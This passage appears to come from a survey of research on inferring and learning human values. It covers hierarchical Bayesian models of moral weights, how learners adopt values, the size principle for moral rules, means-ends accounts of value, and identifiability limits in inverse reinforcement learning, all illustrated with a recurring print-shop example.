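| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | Yes | Yes |

The hierarchical model predicted better than the benchmarks, and its accuracy rose as the sample grew. The third benchmark did not improve with more people because it estimates each respondent's weights separately, and eight yes-or-no judgments are too few to determine 18 weights. The hierarchical model has the same eight judgments from each person but can also draw on other people's choices. Kim and colleagues plotted the accuracies without stating the figures, so the ranking of the models is more certain than the size of the differences between them.

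They attribute the hierarchical model's lead over the third benchmark to the group level. But the benchmark lacks both the group level and the correlations between weights, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of knowing the average person's weights from the benefit of knowing which weights go together. The group was also a random sample of the site's users, so the result shows that other people's judgments help predict a person's own, which is the basic argument for a hierarchical prior, but not that the norms of particular cultures do. The comparison also doesn't test the six principles, because none of the characters is the respondent's relative or friend.

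The researchers also looked at how long 1,727 Americans took to make 22,451 judgments. People answered faster when the model was more certain of what they would choose. The model was not fitted to response times, so this result gives it a little support.

Kim and colleagues presented their approach as an alternative to deep learning, which they said often needed millions of labelled examples. That contrast is out of date because a language model can now judge a new dilemma from a written description. Their model relied on a hand-made table of which characters counted as old or as doctors. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that language models could supply approximate meanings for far richer concepts, such as helpfulness, within a structured model of how people decide. Kim and colleagues also had to assume that everyone in a sample belonged to one group, whereas the 2025 model of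 whom people choose to copy infers hidden groups from those choices.

### Which values a learner adopts

A child who has worked out what her parents, neighbours and classmates value must still form her own values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that she does this using two "meta-values", or preferences about which values to hold.

One is external alignment, which means moving one's own weights closer to those of the people one cares about. The learner picks the weights wₚ that maximise

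−Σ cᵢ × Σ (wₚ − wₚ,ᵢ)²

where wₚ,ᵢ is the weight that person i gives to principle p, and cᵢ is the learner's concern for that person. The best solution is an average of other people's weights in which those the learner cares about most count most. If a girl's concern is 0.9 for her mother and 0.3 for a neighbour, and they give kin weights of 0.6 and 0.2, her own weight for kin will be 0.5. Her new weights may lead her to care about more people, whose values then enter the average in turn. In the simulations, children with a very strong attachment to a caregiver ended up with that caregiver's values, while those with a weaker one ended up closer to the average of their group.

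An average always lies somewhere between the values that went into it, so external alignment cannot explain how a society comes to care about people whom hardly anyone in it cared about before. The other meta-value, internal alignment, can. It is a preference for principles that fit one's feelings about particular people, and the learner maximises

−Σ [cᵢ − Σ wₚ × fₚ(i)]²

The term in brackets is the gap between how much the learner cares about person i and how much weight the learner's principles give that person. Suppose the family-minded owner knows ten strangers and grows fond of one of them, with an attachment of 0.5. Her principles give that person 0.2, but she now feels 0.7. The weights that best fit her feelings change from 0.2 for all people and 0.4 for kin to 0.25 and 0.35. This makes her slightly more generous to the other nine strangers too, although her feelings about them have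 not changed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with and may change his view of other black people too.

They then simulated many generations of agents who started out favouring their relatives and their own group. When 25% of each generation formed an attachment to someone picked at random, impartial principles had the most weight after three generations. When 5% did, very little changed. When 25% formed attachments mostly to those they already met often, impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the others. Without internal alignment, the agents' values barely changed, however many new attachments they formed.

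A society that began with impartial values kept them even when its members formed attachments mainly within their own groups, because a person who already values everyone has no inconsistency to resolve when they grow fond of a neighbour. The researchers call this a moral ratchet, but it holds only for positive feelings. In another simulation, an impartial learner who came to hate one member of another group shifted weight from people in general to its own group. Both results come from simulated agents and assume that people notice conflicts between their feelings and their principles and resolve them by changing the principles. The researchers grant that people may not notice, may live with the inconsistency, or may make an exception for the one person they love.

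### Describing values and acting on them

In this model, inferring someone's values and adopting them are separate steps. A learner can work out exactly how much a neighbour favours his own group and still not copy him, because the learner does not care about the neighbour. A machine that infers values needs the same separation. Suppose the print shop owner asks an AI system to rank the candidates for shift leader, and the system has inferred from her past choices that she gives kin a weight of 0.4. It can predict that she would like her nephew ranked first, but observing more of her choices would not settle whether it should rank him first. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption and others as a moral duty.

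They suggest that machines could acquire values as their simulated learners do, by starting with abstract principles and learning how to weight them partly from the people they observe. But the two meta-values describe how values spread and change, for better or worse. The researchers point out that external alignment works just as well when the admired person is a demagogue. Internal alignment can also make a learner's principles consistent with its hatreds. And because a machine would lack a child's attachment to its mother, its designers would have to decide whose values counted and how much. That decision would largely determine the machine's values.

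In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss both the original model and the Moral Machine version. They call such models a partial solution to the problem that people's preferences depend on the preferences and norms of those around them. But they object that the models still make a person's preferences the target for the AI system. Many social norms are oppressive and lead people to want things that are bad for them, and a model that only records a norm's influence cannot show whether that influence is good.

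Part of this objection does not apply to the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such approaches risk treating preferences as basic, instead of the values behind them, but here the preferences follow from weights on principles, which an observer can inspect. The rest of the objection still applies. If the model infers that women in some community give very little weight to their own welfare, it will treat this as the norm and predict the same for the next woman from that community. It cannot evaluate whether they would be right to want more for themselves.

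As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would learn what its user values and give that a lot of weight, but might refuse a request to harm someone else. For the owner's system, the standards might include fair treatment of all candidates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because annotators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the judgments are fixed when developers collect them, while people and their norms keep changing.

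*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that annotators' judgments can have: as an extension of the designers' judgment, as evidence, or as an exercise of authority. An inferred group norm is evidence of what the group's members value. Showing that it also has authority over how a machine treats them, or outsiders, would take a further argument. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that people have preferences at several levels of abstraction and that it is unclear which level should prevail. A hierarchical model does not resolve this, because its levels reflect how widely a piece of knowledge applies. The model places the group norm above the individual only because the norm helps to predict many people.

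*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues for setting some principles in advance, so that AI systems are always competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. The owner's system could then take her loyalty to her family into account where the law allows, but could not exaggerate her nephew's qualifications.

Pattison (2025) also defends working from people's judgments without settling on such principles first. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* compares RLHF to what political philosophers call non-ideal theory, which tries to reduce evident injustices without first describing a perfectly just society. Annotators can agree that one answer is worse than another, and developers can train a model away from hate speech, without a complete account of the good. Some critics find preference-based methods "normatively thin". In the version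 published in 2026, Pattison replies that local comparisons and constant revision are strengths when people disagree and circumstances are complicated.

This is a good argument against the view that alignment must wait for a theory of justice, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not hold that view. Their role-based standards are also local and open to revision. Pattison's approach relies on judgments about which harms are serious enough to correct first, and these judgments go beyond a record of people's preferences. The two positions are therefore closer than they look. On either view, a designer without a full theory of fairness could tell the owner's system to judge relatives and strangers by the same criteria. That instruction would be a moral decision by the designer, and the weights inferred from the owner's past choices could only help predict whether she would object to it.

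## Values as rules and values as means to ends

The print shop owner may follow a rule never to turn away a relative who needs work, rather than weighing kinship against other principles. Or she may hire relatives as a means to something else, such as preventing theft. Weights, rules and ends can all explain the same hire, but they lead to different predictions about the next one.

### The size principle

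We can model a rule as the set of cases it forbids. Suppose a new employee at the print shop sees the owner tell off three people for damaging a press. A narrow rule might forbid four ways of damaging a press. A wider rule might also forbid four ways of letting damage happen, such as not reporting a leak. If each telling-off is a random draw from the cases the rule forbids, the three examples have a probability of (1/4)³ under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ under the wider one. They favour the narrow rule by 2³, or 8 to 1.

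For any rule that covers all n examples, the likelihood is

P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)ⁿ

If a rule fails to cover even one example, its likelihood is zero, so a single telling-off for an unreported leak would eliminate the narrow rule. Among rules that cover every example, narrower ones have a higher likelihood, which psychologists call the size principle. It follows from Bayes' rule and the assumption of random examples, so a learner needs no separate preference for narrow rules.

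Children seem to learn words in this way. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes a study in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word. Those who heard it used for one Dalmatian applied it to dogs in general, while those who heard it used for three Dalmatians applied it only to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be odd for all three examples to be the same breed.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the same principle to explain why people's moral rules are often narrower than a utilitarian's would be. For example, many people think it worse to cause a harm than to allow it. Some researchers trace such distinctions to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language. The paper instead explains them through learning. The harms a person causes are a subset of the harms they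 cause or allow, so if adults mostly scold children for things they have done, a rule against causing harm explains the scolding better than a rule against causing or allowing it.

### Acts and outcomes

In the experiments behind this account, people saw examples of rule violations and then judged new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, explains that people counted failures to prevent harm as violations only if the examples included omissions and not just harmful acts. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that people inferred a rule about acts from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome.

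The size principle is too weak to explain this alone. In the print shop, one telling-off favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, which leaves a learner with no initial preference a one-in-three chance that the wide rule is correct. People who conclude so much from one example probably expected a rule about acts already. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation is an overhypothesis, which people form because most of the rules they learn are about acts. In three studies, they changed which rules people met first:

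| Study | One group learned | The other group learned | What the first group was more likely to think about a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three rules against allowing an outcome | Three rules against producing an outcome | It forbids allowing the outcome |
| 2 | Three rules against allowing an outcome | One such rule | It forbids allowing the outcome |
| 3 | Laws that cover accidents | Laws that cover only intentional acts | It covers accidents |

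A learner who just counts rules would show the same pattern as in the second study. Suppose their past experience amounts to nine rules about acts and one about outcomes. After learning one more outcome rule, they would give the next rule a 2/11 (18%) chance of being about outcomes. After learning three more, they would give it a 4/13 (31%) chance. But adults have met far more than ten rules, and if they counted them all equally, three more would hardly change what they expect. The participants may have treated the experiment's rules as a separate kind, much as children treat solid and non-solid things differently when they learn names.

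The studies show that experience can change the expectation in people who already have it, but not that children first acquire it from experience, because experience could also change an innate bias.

### Whom a rule covers

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 inhabitants, most often divided between two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that marked four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule, and judged whether ribbon-wearers in the other group were breaking it too.

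If the island had 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles, 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wore ribbons. Under a rule against all ribbons, the chance that four random violators would all be Glerks is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. If Glerks were 80% of the island, the chance would be 41%, so four Glerks would be unsurprising. The last column of the table shows how strongly a Bayesian learner would have to favour the wider rule in advance to give the same answers as the participants:

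| Sampled group's share of the island | Participants who applied the rule to the other group | Learner with no initial preference | Initial odds needed to match the participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | Under 1% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 6% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 48% | 29% | 2 to 1 |

Group size changed the answers in the predicted direction, but people applied the rule to the other group more often than the unbiased learner did. Partington and colleagues infer that people are biased towards rules that cover everyone, perhaps because of an overhypothesis about norms. Such a bias cannot fully explain the answers, because no single set of initial odds fits all three rows. People responded to group size much less than the size principle implies, perhaps because they doubted that the four examples were a random sample. If the experimenters had simply decided to show Glerks, the number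 of Glerks on the island would be irrelevant.

In a second study, with 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds answered much as the adults did. They limited the rule to the sampled group in 33% of usable trials when that group was a 20% minority and in 18% when it was an 80% majority. The five- and six-year-olds did so in only 8% and 15%, respectively. This is evidence against the view that children automatically assume a group's rules apply only to that group.

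A machine that learns rules from records of complaints would have to consider how its examples were selected. People notice more easily that a colleague has broken a press than that he failed to report a leak, so they will complain more often about acts than about omissions, even if everyone condemns both. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A learner that ignored how its examples were selected could conclude that people do not mind omissions.

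May also doubts that statistical learning explains how people revise their rules. Many Americans came to accept gay people after a relative or friend came out, because they could not consistently love that person and reject everyone like them. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that people acquire moral rules through general learning but denies that this learning is Bayesian. The island experiment fits either view, because people used the right evidence but gave it the wrong weight.

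Rules also leave some cases uncovered, and a person may then assume either that they are free to act or that they need permission. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, ran experiments on when learners assume that they are free. An AI system also needs some basis for deciding whether it may email the owner's customers if she has never mentioned it.

### Norms that people share

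An observer can learn about a rule from everyone it applies to, but one person's tastes are much weaker evidence of another's. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, model a norm as a constraint that applies to everyone in a setting, alongside each person's own wants. They gave 200 US adults two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has been watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Darcy sees Avery drop some paper in the street.

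Some participants estimated how likely the norm was and how norms and wants would affect people's actions. The researchers built these estimates into five models, then compared the models' conclusions with the judgments of other participants, who had learned what the characters did. The table gives the correlations:

| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both wants and actions | 0.94 | 0.93 |
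| Norms affect actions but not wants | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing wants | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Wants alone | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Norms alone | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Participants thought the norm less likely after someone broke it and more likely again after someone else objected. Tan and Ong prefer the first model, but in the tray story it did no better than a model based on wants alone. They base this preference on the litter story and on participants' direct estimates, in which norms changed both what people wanted and what they did. Many participants were sure from the start that the norms existed, so the stories were a poor test of how people discover an unfamiliar norm.

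The owner of the print shop may hire relatives only because everyone in town expects it. If the employee has heard neighbours criticise another owner for turning away a cousin, he has evidence of this norm and should infer less from the hiring of a relative about how much this owner cares for her family.

### From the purpose of a rule to other values

A learner can know exactly which cases a rule covers without knowing what the rule is for. *Learning social rules* argues that moral rules, unlike arbitrary ones, should still be defensible when someone asks what they are for. For example, it is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that applies to men but not to women, so anyone who asks why men can vote has a reason to extend the right to women.

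People seem to adjust how much they rely on rules according to the results. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 people realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of each decision before making the next. Over 13 choices, they moved towards whichever way of deciding had worked out better. This suggests that people hold some rules partly as means to an end.

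In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that the relation between means and ends can help a machine predict values that people have never shown. For example, he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. An AI system that learns from his behaviour would have to predict this value from his other values, which he calls the value generalization problem. Statistics about other people can solve it for music recommendations, but they are less useful when circumstances are very personal, and they provide no precedent for a new kind of catastrophe. The problem gets worse as AI systems become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has had a chance to express a view on.

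His answer is that people want many things because of what those things lead to. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because he presumably values his health. The value of an outcome o is then

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what o is worth to the person in itself, and each xᵢ is a further outcome that o may affect. The impact on an outcome x is

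Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]

The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it does not. All the probabilities are the person's own.

In his main example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she believes it will reduce her risk of flu from 0.4 to 0.1. Flu is worth −10 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she neither likes nor dislikes the injection itself. Then

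V(vaccination) = 0 + (0.1 × −10) − (0.4 × −10) = −1 + 4 = 3

Standard reinforcement learning would instead calculate the total expected value after the vaccination, which is −1. Someone whose natural immunity already kept the risk at 0.1 would get the same total, even though the vaccination would be worth nothing to them. The formula must also use the effect Miriam thinks the vaccination has. If vaccinated people catch flu less often partly because they are more careful, the part of the difference due to their care should not count. De Font-Reaulx therefore uses probabilities for an imagined intervention, like flipping a switch to see what it does.

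An observer can infer from Miriam's vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, and therefore that she would like colleagues with flu to stay at home. A system that recorded vaccination as rewarding in itself could not make the second inference, and might offer her another vaccination. De Font-Reaulx blames simple utility functions, which can represent how much Miriam values vaccination but not why. This criticism does not apply to every form of inverse reinforcement learning, because a designer can attach a negative reward to having flu and add a model of how vaccination changes the risk. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the tools for this.

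### What the argument needs

To use the formula, an observer needs to know what Miriam believes, whether or not it is true. A value of 3 for vaccination fits a flu worth −10 and a risk reduction of 0.3, but it also fits a flu worth −30 and a reduction of 0.1. Someone who refuses the vaccination may dread flu as much as someone who accepts it, but think the vaccine is useless. A person may have no relevant beliefs about a completely new technology. The observer would then have to use its own predictions, and would be estimating what the person would want if they shared those predictions.

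Each chain of reasons ends in a basic value, something the person values for itself. The formula takes these basic values as given, so they must come from another source. The inference about Macron's cousin works because nearly everyone values their health, and a prior learned from many people would reflect that. Without such a prior, we couldn't rule out that Miriam simply likes injections. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, but his argument shows only that many values derive from others. Some of the values he lists, such as the preservation of the tiger, could be basic for many people. The more basic values there are, and the more they vary between people, the less useful the formula is.

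He reports no experiment. He cites neuroscience research as evidence that people calculate expected value, but that research does not test how well an observer could use the formula to predict attitudes to new outcomes. Some attitudes also have little to do with consequences. For example, many people who know a spider is harmless still do not want it in their bedroom. A direct test would measure people's beliefs and basic values, use them to calculate attitudes to outcomes those people had never considered, and check whether these predictions were better than ones based on what similar people want.

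### Three things called hierarchical

Researchers use the word "hierarchical" for three different structures:

| Structure | Upper level | Lower level | In the print shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of a prior | What people in general value | What one person values | Most owners in town favour relatives, so this one probably does |
| Means and ends | What a person values for itself | What they value because it leads there | The owner wants honest staff so that her business survives |
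| Plans and subplans | A whole task | Familiar routines for parts of it | To fill a vacancy, the owner always starts by ringing her aunt |

A model can have any of these without the others. A Bayesian model is hierarchical in the statistical sense only if its prior has levels. Plans and subplans belong in the choice model because they describe how people get from their values to their actions. If most of the people the owner's aunt knows who need work are relatives, the phone call alone could fill the shop with family.

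Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt to allow for such routines. They imagine someone who crosses a city by taxi because she is used to choosing between taxis and walking. Borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster, but she does not think of it. An observer who assumed she had considered every option could wrongly conclude she likes sitting in taxis.

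In one simulation, a taxi driver moved around a grid of 25 squares. The driver lost one point for each move, except for moves into certain squares, of which there were at most five, and an observer had to infer which squares these were. The driver knew some ready-made routes, which were useful but not always the best. After five trips, an observer that allowed for such routes, without knowing which ones the driver had, gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55. An observer that ignored them gave it less than 0.03. In a related test, an observer that ignored ready-made routes gave the true reward function a lower probability as it saw more trips.

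The gain was smaller with real people than with the simulated driver, which planned exactly as the better observer assumed. Cundy and Filan used records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. Given the first part of a player's path, the model had to identify which of two equally distant pages was the player's target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding routines for reaching often-visited pages, such as the one on the United States, raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%. A 2012 method that used hand-made features was still more accurate.

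### Telling weights, rules and ends apart

Suppose the print shop owner has given an evening shift to a relative several times when a stranger also wanted it. Each shift was worth 2 units of welfare to the relative and 3 to the stranger. She may put a weight of 0.4 on kin, like the family-minded owner described earlier. She may follow a rule that relatives get first refusal. Or she may want honest people on the evening shift, because evening workers handle the day's cash, and think that relatives are less likely to steal.

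Then the shop stops taking cash. Her nephew wants an evening shift that would be worth 1 unit to him and 5 to a stranger who is in debt. The weights account uses the earlier formula with β = 5, and the rule account allows for a 5% chance that she breaks her rule:

| Account | What matters now | Chance that the nephew gets the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.36 for the nephew, 0.6 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.60 for the stranger | 23% |
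| Rule | The nephew is a relative | 95% |
| Means and ends | There is no cash to steal, so she has no reason to prefer either | 50% |

Giving the nephew the shift favours the rule over the weights by about 4 to 1 and over means and ends by about 2 to 1. Giving it to the stranger favours the weights over the rule by about 15 to 1, but over means and ends by only 1.5 to 1.

More choices like the earlier ones would help little, because all three accounts predict that the relative will usually get the shift. An observer needs choices that vary the stakes and the cash separately. Choices about in-laws or old family friends would show how far a rule extends. The observer could also ask the owner whether she thinks strangers steal, or notice whether she criticises other owners who turn their relatives away. Someone who merely cares more about her own family has no particular reason to object to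 what other owners do.

A hierarchical model can treat the form of a person's values as an unknown and learn from many people which forms are common, as the blicket model learned whether causes act alone or together. It should also allow for people who combine forms or change from one to another. The owner might weigh up small favours but refuse on principle to sack a relative. Maier and colleagues found that people shifted between rules and cost–benefit reasoning within 13 choices.

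## What choices leave undetermined

The print shop owner's earlier decisions about evening shifts could not separate weights, rules and ends, but a decision under new conditions could. Some explanations of a person's behaviour predict the same choices in every situation the person could face under present conditions, so watching for longer cannot tell them apart. In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data would single out its true value. Even if people chose exactly as the softmax formula says, with no unknown biases, and the observer knew this, unlimited choices would not identify the scale of a person's values or show whether the person values an act or its consequences.

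### The scale of values

In the softmax formula, β multiplies every utility, so doubling all the utilities and halving β changes no choice probability. A family-first owner with utilities of 6 and 4 and a β of 0.5 would hire her cousin 73% of the time, just as she did with utilities of 3 and 2 and a β of 1. Her choices reveal only β times the difference in utility.

Modellers set the scale by convention. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make the weights on their moral principles add up to 1, and developers of reward models usually hold β fixed. Any such convention works for predicting one person's choices, but the choice of convention matters when comparing people. Suppose one owner picks her cousin 73% of the time and another picks hers 95% of the time. The second owner may care about three times as much which candidate gets the job, or she may choose about three times as carefully. A system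 that had to give a benefit to whichever owner cared more could not tell from their choices which owner that was. If it assumed the same β for both, it would conclude that the second owner cared more, but only because of that assumption.

### Rewards now and rewards later

A harder problem arises when choices affect what happens afterwards. Suppose the owner decides each month whether to offer next month's evening shift to a relative or a stranger, and whoever gets the offer accepts. She may like having a relative around, or she may like making the offer, perhaps because it pleases her aunt. The last two columns give a monthly reward function for each explanation:

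| On the shift this month | Gets the offer for next month | Reward if she likes having a relative around | Reward if she likes making the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Relative | 2 | 1.8 |
| Relative | Stranger | 2 | 0 |
| Stranger | Relative | 0 | 1.8 |
| Stranger | Stranger | 0 | 0 |

Let β be 1, and let a reward next month count for 0.9 times as much as the same reward now. If the owner likes having a relative around, offering the shift to a relative gives her a reward of 2 next month, which is worth 1.8 now. If she likes making the offer itself, she gets a reward of 1.8 immediately. Either way, she offers the shift to a relative with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)), or 86%, every month.

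This is an instance of a general rule. Write s for the current situation, a for the action, s′ for the next situation and γ for the discount on next month's rewards (0.9 here). Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each situation. The new reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

produces the same behaviour as r, where E[…] is the average over the situations that might follow. To see why, let V(s) be the long-run value of being in situation s under r, and suppose that under r′ it is V(s) + Φ(s). The long-run value of an action under r is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]. Under r′ it becomes

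Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)] + γ × E[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

Every action available in a situation gains the same amount, so the softmax probabilities do not change. The value of the situation also rises by Φ(s), as assumed. The first reward function in the table becomes the second if Φ is −2 when a relative is on the shift and 0 when a stranger is.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that no other reward functions fit, provided the observer knows β, γ and what each action leads to. With n situations and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions. In the print shop, two numbers remain free. One is a constant added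 to every reward. The other sets the balance between the value of having a relative around and the value of making the offer, which can take any values as long as 0.9 times the value of having a relative around plus the value of making the offer equals 1.8.

These reward functions can still predict different behaviour if conditions change. Suppose the owner's relatives find other work and accept only one offer in ten, so that a stranger usually fills the shift. If she likes having a relative around, offering a relative the shift is now worth only 0.18 to her, and she will do so 54% of the time. If she likes making the offer itself, she will still make it 86% of the time. Similarly, in De Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam might have valued the vaccination for itself or because it prevented flu.

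Some predictions are the same whichever reward function is right. For example, if the town paid owners a bonus worth 1 for each offer to a stranger, the advantage of choosing a relative would fall from 1.8 to 0.8 under both explanations, and the owner would choose a relative 69% of the time. The predictions match because the bonus adds a known amount to her rewards and doesn't change the consequences of her offers. Rawat and Rust cite research on which kinds of prediction don't depend on the reward function chosen.

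Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming a reward for one action in each situation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls this a normalisation, which does not restrict the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Kang's description holds as long as conditions stay the same. Assuming that an offer to a stranger is always worth 0 selects the reward function of an owner who likes making the offer to a relative, and this fits her present behaviour perfectly. But if she likes having relatives around, then once relatives start to decline, the model will predict that she makes them an offer 86% of the time instead of 54%.

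Other conventions carry the same risk. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward function. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability fits any behaviour. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods tacitly make a similar assumption, which amounts to treating people as if they ignored the future.

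### Ties that data cannot break

A prior can rank reward functions that fit equally well, but the choices cannot correct the ranking. For two models M₁ and M₂ and data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

If both models give the data the same probability, the ratio in the first bracket is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds no matter how much data arrives. An employee who starts by thinking that the owner is four times as likely to enjoy making the offer as to enjoy the company will still think so after 10,000 months.

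This also applies to hierarchical models, because M₁ and M₂ stand for complete models with all their levels. In one model, every owner in town might like having relatives around, some more than others. In the other, they might all like making the offer, and the strength of that preference would vary across owners in the same way. If everyone's relatives always accept, both models give the same probability to every choice by every owner in town.

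*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) reports a simulation with two causal structures that passive observation cannot distinguish. Each structure had its own prior over the strengths of its links. Because these priors are part of the model, the two complete models gave the data different probabilities. The posterior odds settled at a constant that depended on the priors, and the data ended up favouring the wrong structure.

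Statisticians have disagreed about how much this matters. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1. But he warns that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* adds that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate only for quantities that the data identify.

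Lindley is right that the calculation always produces an answer, but the answer looks the same whether or not evidence supports it. A system could report 80% confidence about the owner's motive after 10,000 observations, none of which had any bearing on it.

### Learning from other people

A hierarchical model can still reduce the ambiguity about one person if other people have faced conditions in which the possible explanations predict different choices. Suppose each owner either likes having relatives around or likes making the offer, with the strengths in the table. The employee considers every possible proportion of the two kinds of owner equally likely. He therefore starts with a 50% probability that his own employer likes having relatives around, and nothing she does while her relatives accept every offer will change that probability.

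He then learns about ten other owners whose relatives usually decline. Each offer that one of them makes to a stranger is 3.2 times as likely if the owner likes company (46% against 14%). After enough offers, he concludes that nine of the ten like having relatives around. The formula that Vélez and Gweon used for teams and fruits now gives a probability of (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 83%, that the next owner does too. He therefore assigns 83% to his employer, although she has done nothing new. If her relatives began to decline, he would expect her to offer them the shift 60% of the time, down from 70% before he knew about the other owners.

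This is consistent with the result about odds. The two explanations still give her own choices the same probability, but the probability of the other owners' choices depends on the split between the two kinds of owner. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show more generally that data can be informative about an unidentified quantity through a prior that links it to an identified one.

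He can learn only so much this way. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls a quantity unidentified if, once the other quantities are known, the data add nothing to what one believes about it. Once the employee knows how owners in the town are split, he learns nothing more about his employer from her choices under the old conditions. If 83% of owners like having relatives around, he will stay 83% confident that she does, and he will be just as confident about the owners who don't. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) makes the general point that some uncertainty usually remains even with infinite data, unless the prior rules out the alternatives.

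The inference also depends on her resembling the other owners. Their relatives may decline because those owners treat family badly, and if so, the owners may be a poor basis for conclusions about her. We cannot tell from her behaviour under the old conditions whether she resembles them in this way.

### Changing the environment

It is more informative to see the same person under different conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that choices in two sufficiently different environments, or at two discount rates, identify a reward function up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test that is easy to run. For each action a, write the block

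[ I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

where T₁(a) and T₂(a) hold the probabilities of moving between situations in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. Then stack the blocks for all the actions. With n situations, the two sets of choices identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, its number of independent rows, is 2n − 1. In the print shop n is 2, and comparing months when relatives always accept with months when one in ten accepts gives a rank of 3. Seeing the owner in both conditions would therefore be enough.

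A difference in patience would also be enough. If next month's rewards counted for half as much, an owner who likes having relatives around would offer them the shift 73% of the time, while one who likes making the offer would still do so 86% of the time.

These results require the choosers to share one reward function. That is plausible for the same owner in different years, if her values stay the same, but much less so for different owners. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes a different requirement by allowing several imperfect choosers. Adding a chooser never enlarges the set of reward functions that fit, and the paper gives the exact conditions under which the set shrinks. But the observer must know how far from optimal each chooser is.

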